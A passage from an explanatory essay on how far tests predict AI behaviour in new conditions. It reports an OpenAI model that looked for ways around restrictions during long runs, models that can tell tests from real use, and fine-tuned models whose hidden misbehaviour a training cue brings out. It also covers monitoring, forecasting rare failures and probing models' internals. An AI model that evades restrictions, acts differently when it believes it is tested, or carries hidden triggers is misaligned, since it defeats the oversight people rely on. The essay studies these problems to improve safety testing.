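The tests may have been adequate for what they covered. OpenAI had designed them for models that worked for shorter periods, and it had seen such models give up. In the new case, both the model and the length of the work had changed. A test that ended after half an hour would have accurately recorded no breach in the case that took an hour. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, so a model's behaviour in the first ten minutes may be a poor sample of its behaviour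 on the second day.

OpenAI made new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When it replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since restoring access.

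This is the company's account of its own product, and a few weeks of limited use cannot establish how rare such behaviour is. The replays also used situations that had already caused trouble, so they showed only how the safeguards deal with known failures. OpenAI writes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it argues for releasing a model to a few users first and keeping the means to stop it.

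That policy limits the damage from a wrong prediction, as does the wait between volunteers that Duff's inquiry recommended after Northwick Park. It also produces a record from real conditions, but only those that have come up so far, and someone has to notice the failure. A model that behaves harmlessly with staff at an AI company may receive requests from the public that no member of staff would make.

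### One system and a trend across systems

People who forecast AI progress often want to know what the next generation of systems will be able to do. They measure successive models and extrapolate the trend. The trend can be reliable even when nobody can predict how any single model will behave, just as an insurer can predict how many customers will have car accidents next year without knowing which ones.

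METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures what it calls a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The carpenter would have the same trouble if her heaviest weight were 20 kilograms and every joint held it. She would know that the glue could bear at least 20 kilograms, but she would need heavier weights to tell it apart from a much stronger glue. Forecasters who extend METR's line past 16 hours have a similar problem, because they cannot yet check the line well against the models that have passed that point.

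Predictions from a trend can also be wrong within the measured range. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a trend in the computer-security tasks that models can complete by themselves, and newer models exceeded it. Small differences in the assumed rate of improvement soon produce large differences in the forecast. If models can complete one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every seven months, they will complete tasks of a little over three hours in a year. If it doubles every four months, they will complete eight-hour tasks.

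Even an accurate trend in ability would not have shown OpenAI what its long-running model would do when it met a restriction. The trend might have predicted that the model could keep working for longer, but a chart of task lengths contains no information about whether the model was disposed to use the extra time to look for a way round. The insurer's figures have a similar limit. They can be used to set a fair price for ten thousand drivers, but a passenger cannot use them to work out whether a particular driver will stop at the next red light.

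### Wider tests and statistical forecasts

The most direct remedy is to test in more conditions. The coin experiments are encouraging because a little variety in the coin's position during training changed what the agent learned. The training levels already varied in layout, enemies and obstacles, but that variety had not helped. As with drug combinations, nobody can try every mixture of circumstances, so testers need some idea of which ones matter. They can get it from failures seen in use and from the contents of the training data.

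More tests under the same conditions serve a different purpose, which is to detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives no bad answers in a thousand tests. A model that gives bad answers 0.3 per cent of the time would still achieve this about one time in twenty. A company that expects a million requests a day would therefore have to allow for as many as 3,000 bad answers a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a better method than counting failures. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond in a particular bad way, even if it had not done so when tested. Most of these probabilities are tiny. The researchers studied the largest ones and how the maximum grows with the number of requests.

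In a simplified case, the worst request in a hundred has one chance in a million of producing a bad answer, the worst in a thousand has one in 100,000, and the worst in ten thousand has one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst request in ten million will have one chance in ten, so the company can expect some bad answers even though nobody has seen one yet. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

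The method can forecast behaviour over a larger number of requests but not over different kinds of request, because it assumes that the ten million requests will come from the same source as the ten thousand. If Dubiński and colleagues had tested their model only on ordinary questions, its answers would have been a poor basis for forecasting how it would respond to customers who run a fishing fleet.

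### Inspection of internal mechanisms

Locke thought that we could predict what opium does if we could see its minute parts. Engineers can read every number in an AI system, but they don't know what the numbers do and have to find out by experiment.

Heidari and colleagues took sixteen pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They recorded the activity inside each of six models for every prompt and averaged the differences within the pairs. This average gives a direction in the space of a model's possible internal states, and researchers can measure how far along it the model's state lies for any new prompt. On fresh examples, the best layer of each model separated tests from chats with a score above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

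A signal that correlates with tests might have no effect on a model's behaviour. To check this, the researchers pushed the internal state of four of the models along this direction while each model was writing. Pushing it towards the "evaluator" side could make the models mention being tested more often, though the size of the effect varied greatly between models. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result.

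But the signal was unreliable. In some models it worked well in one layer and performed at or below chance in another. On individual prompts, it hardly agreed with the models' statements about being tested. To choose the best layer, the researchers needed examples already known to be tests or chats. An unfamiliar condition provides no such examples, so anyone using the signal there must assume that it still indicates what it did before. This is the extrapolator's circle again, applied to a model's internal signals instead of to rats.

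Internal evidence can still help with predictions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity that test questions produced in models before narrow fine-tuning, and from it could predict how well aligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards. This could help a company that wants a warning before it fine-tunes a model, but someone must first work out the relationship between the activity and later alignment from models that have already had that fine-tuning.

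### Whether behaviour identifies a disposition

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, gives a general reason for not relying on test results alone, arguing that outputs under sampled conditions "do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them". A model's refusal of a harmful request may look the same whether the model has a stable tendency to avoid harm, has learned to refuse anything with certain words in it, or is responding to signs of a test.

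She considers behavioural tests indispensable and inspection necessary but not sufficient. Finding a pattern that someone has labelled "honesty" does not show that the pattern functions as honesty in unfamiliar situations.

Zare suggests an experiment that combines the two. An investigator temporarily disturbs a model's internal state, then checks whether its good behaviour returns in situations without the original cues. She must do the same to a second model that behaves identically in tests but learned to do so in another way, for example by responding to signs of a test. If both recover alike, the experiment has not distinguished them. Recovery would also not prove that a disposition is good, since a bad one may be just as stable.

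Her main claim applies the underdetermination of the carpenter's notebook to AI, and it is correct. But test results can still carry information about new cases. Bellot and colleagues proved that behaviour can sometimes rule out particular decisions in a new setting even when it cannot single one out. Domingues and colleagues provide evidence that quite crude tests can predict a good deal in practice.

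They gave their 104 fine-tuned models both Betley's eight questions and their own much longer test. The rank correlation between the two results was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two models with the same score on the eight questions typically differed by only 0.04 in their average shift on the long test, compared with 0.24 for two models with different scores. The eight questions alone would therefore have given a fair estimate of how badly a model had been affected overall.

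Among pairs of models with identical scores on a short test of eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on the test on average, but their discrimination had shifted by 0.18. The test would be enough for a firm that wants to reject the worst of several models, but a firm that plans to use a model to sort job applications should test it for discrimination.

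The long test also left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, reasonably, since a model trained on bad code can be expected to write bad code. But cues from the training data brought out the hidden behaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' models. The agreement between the two tests therefore does not show that either would have caught a model that misbehaves only in response to such a cue, for example a mention of fish.
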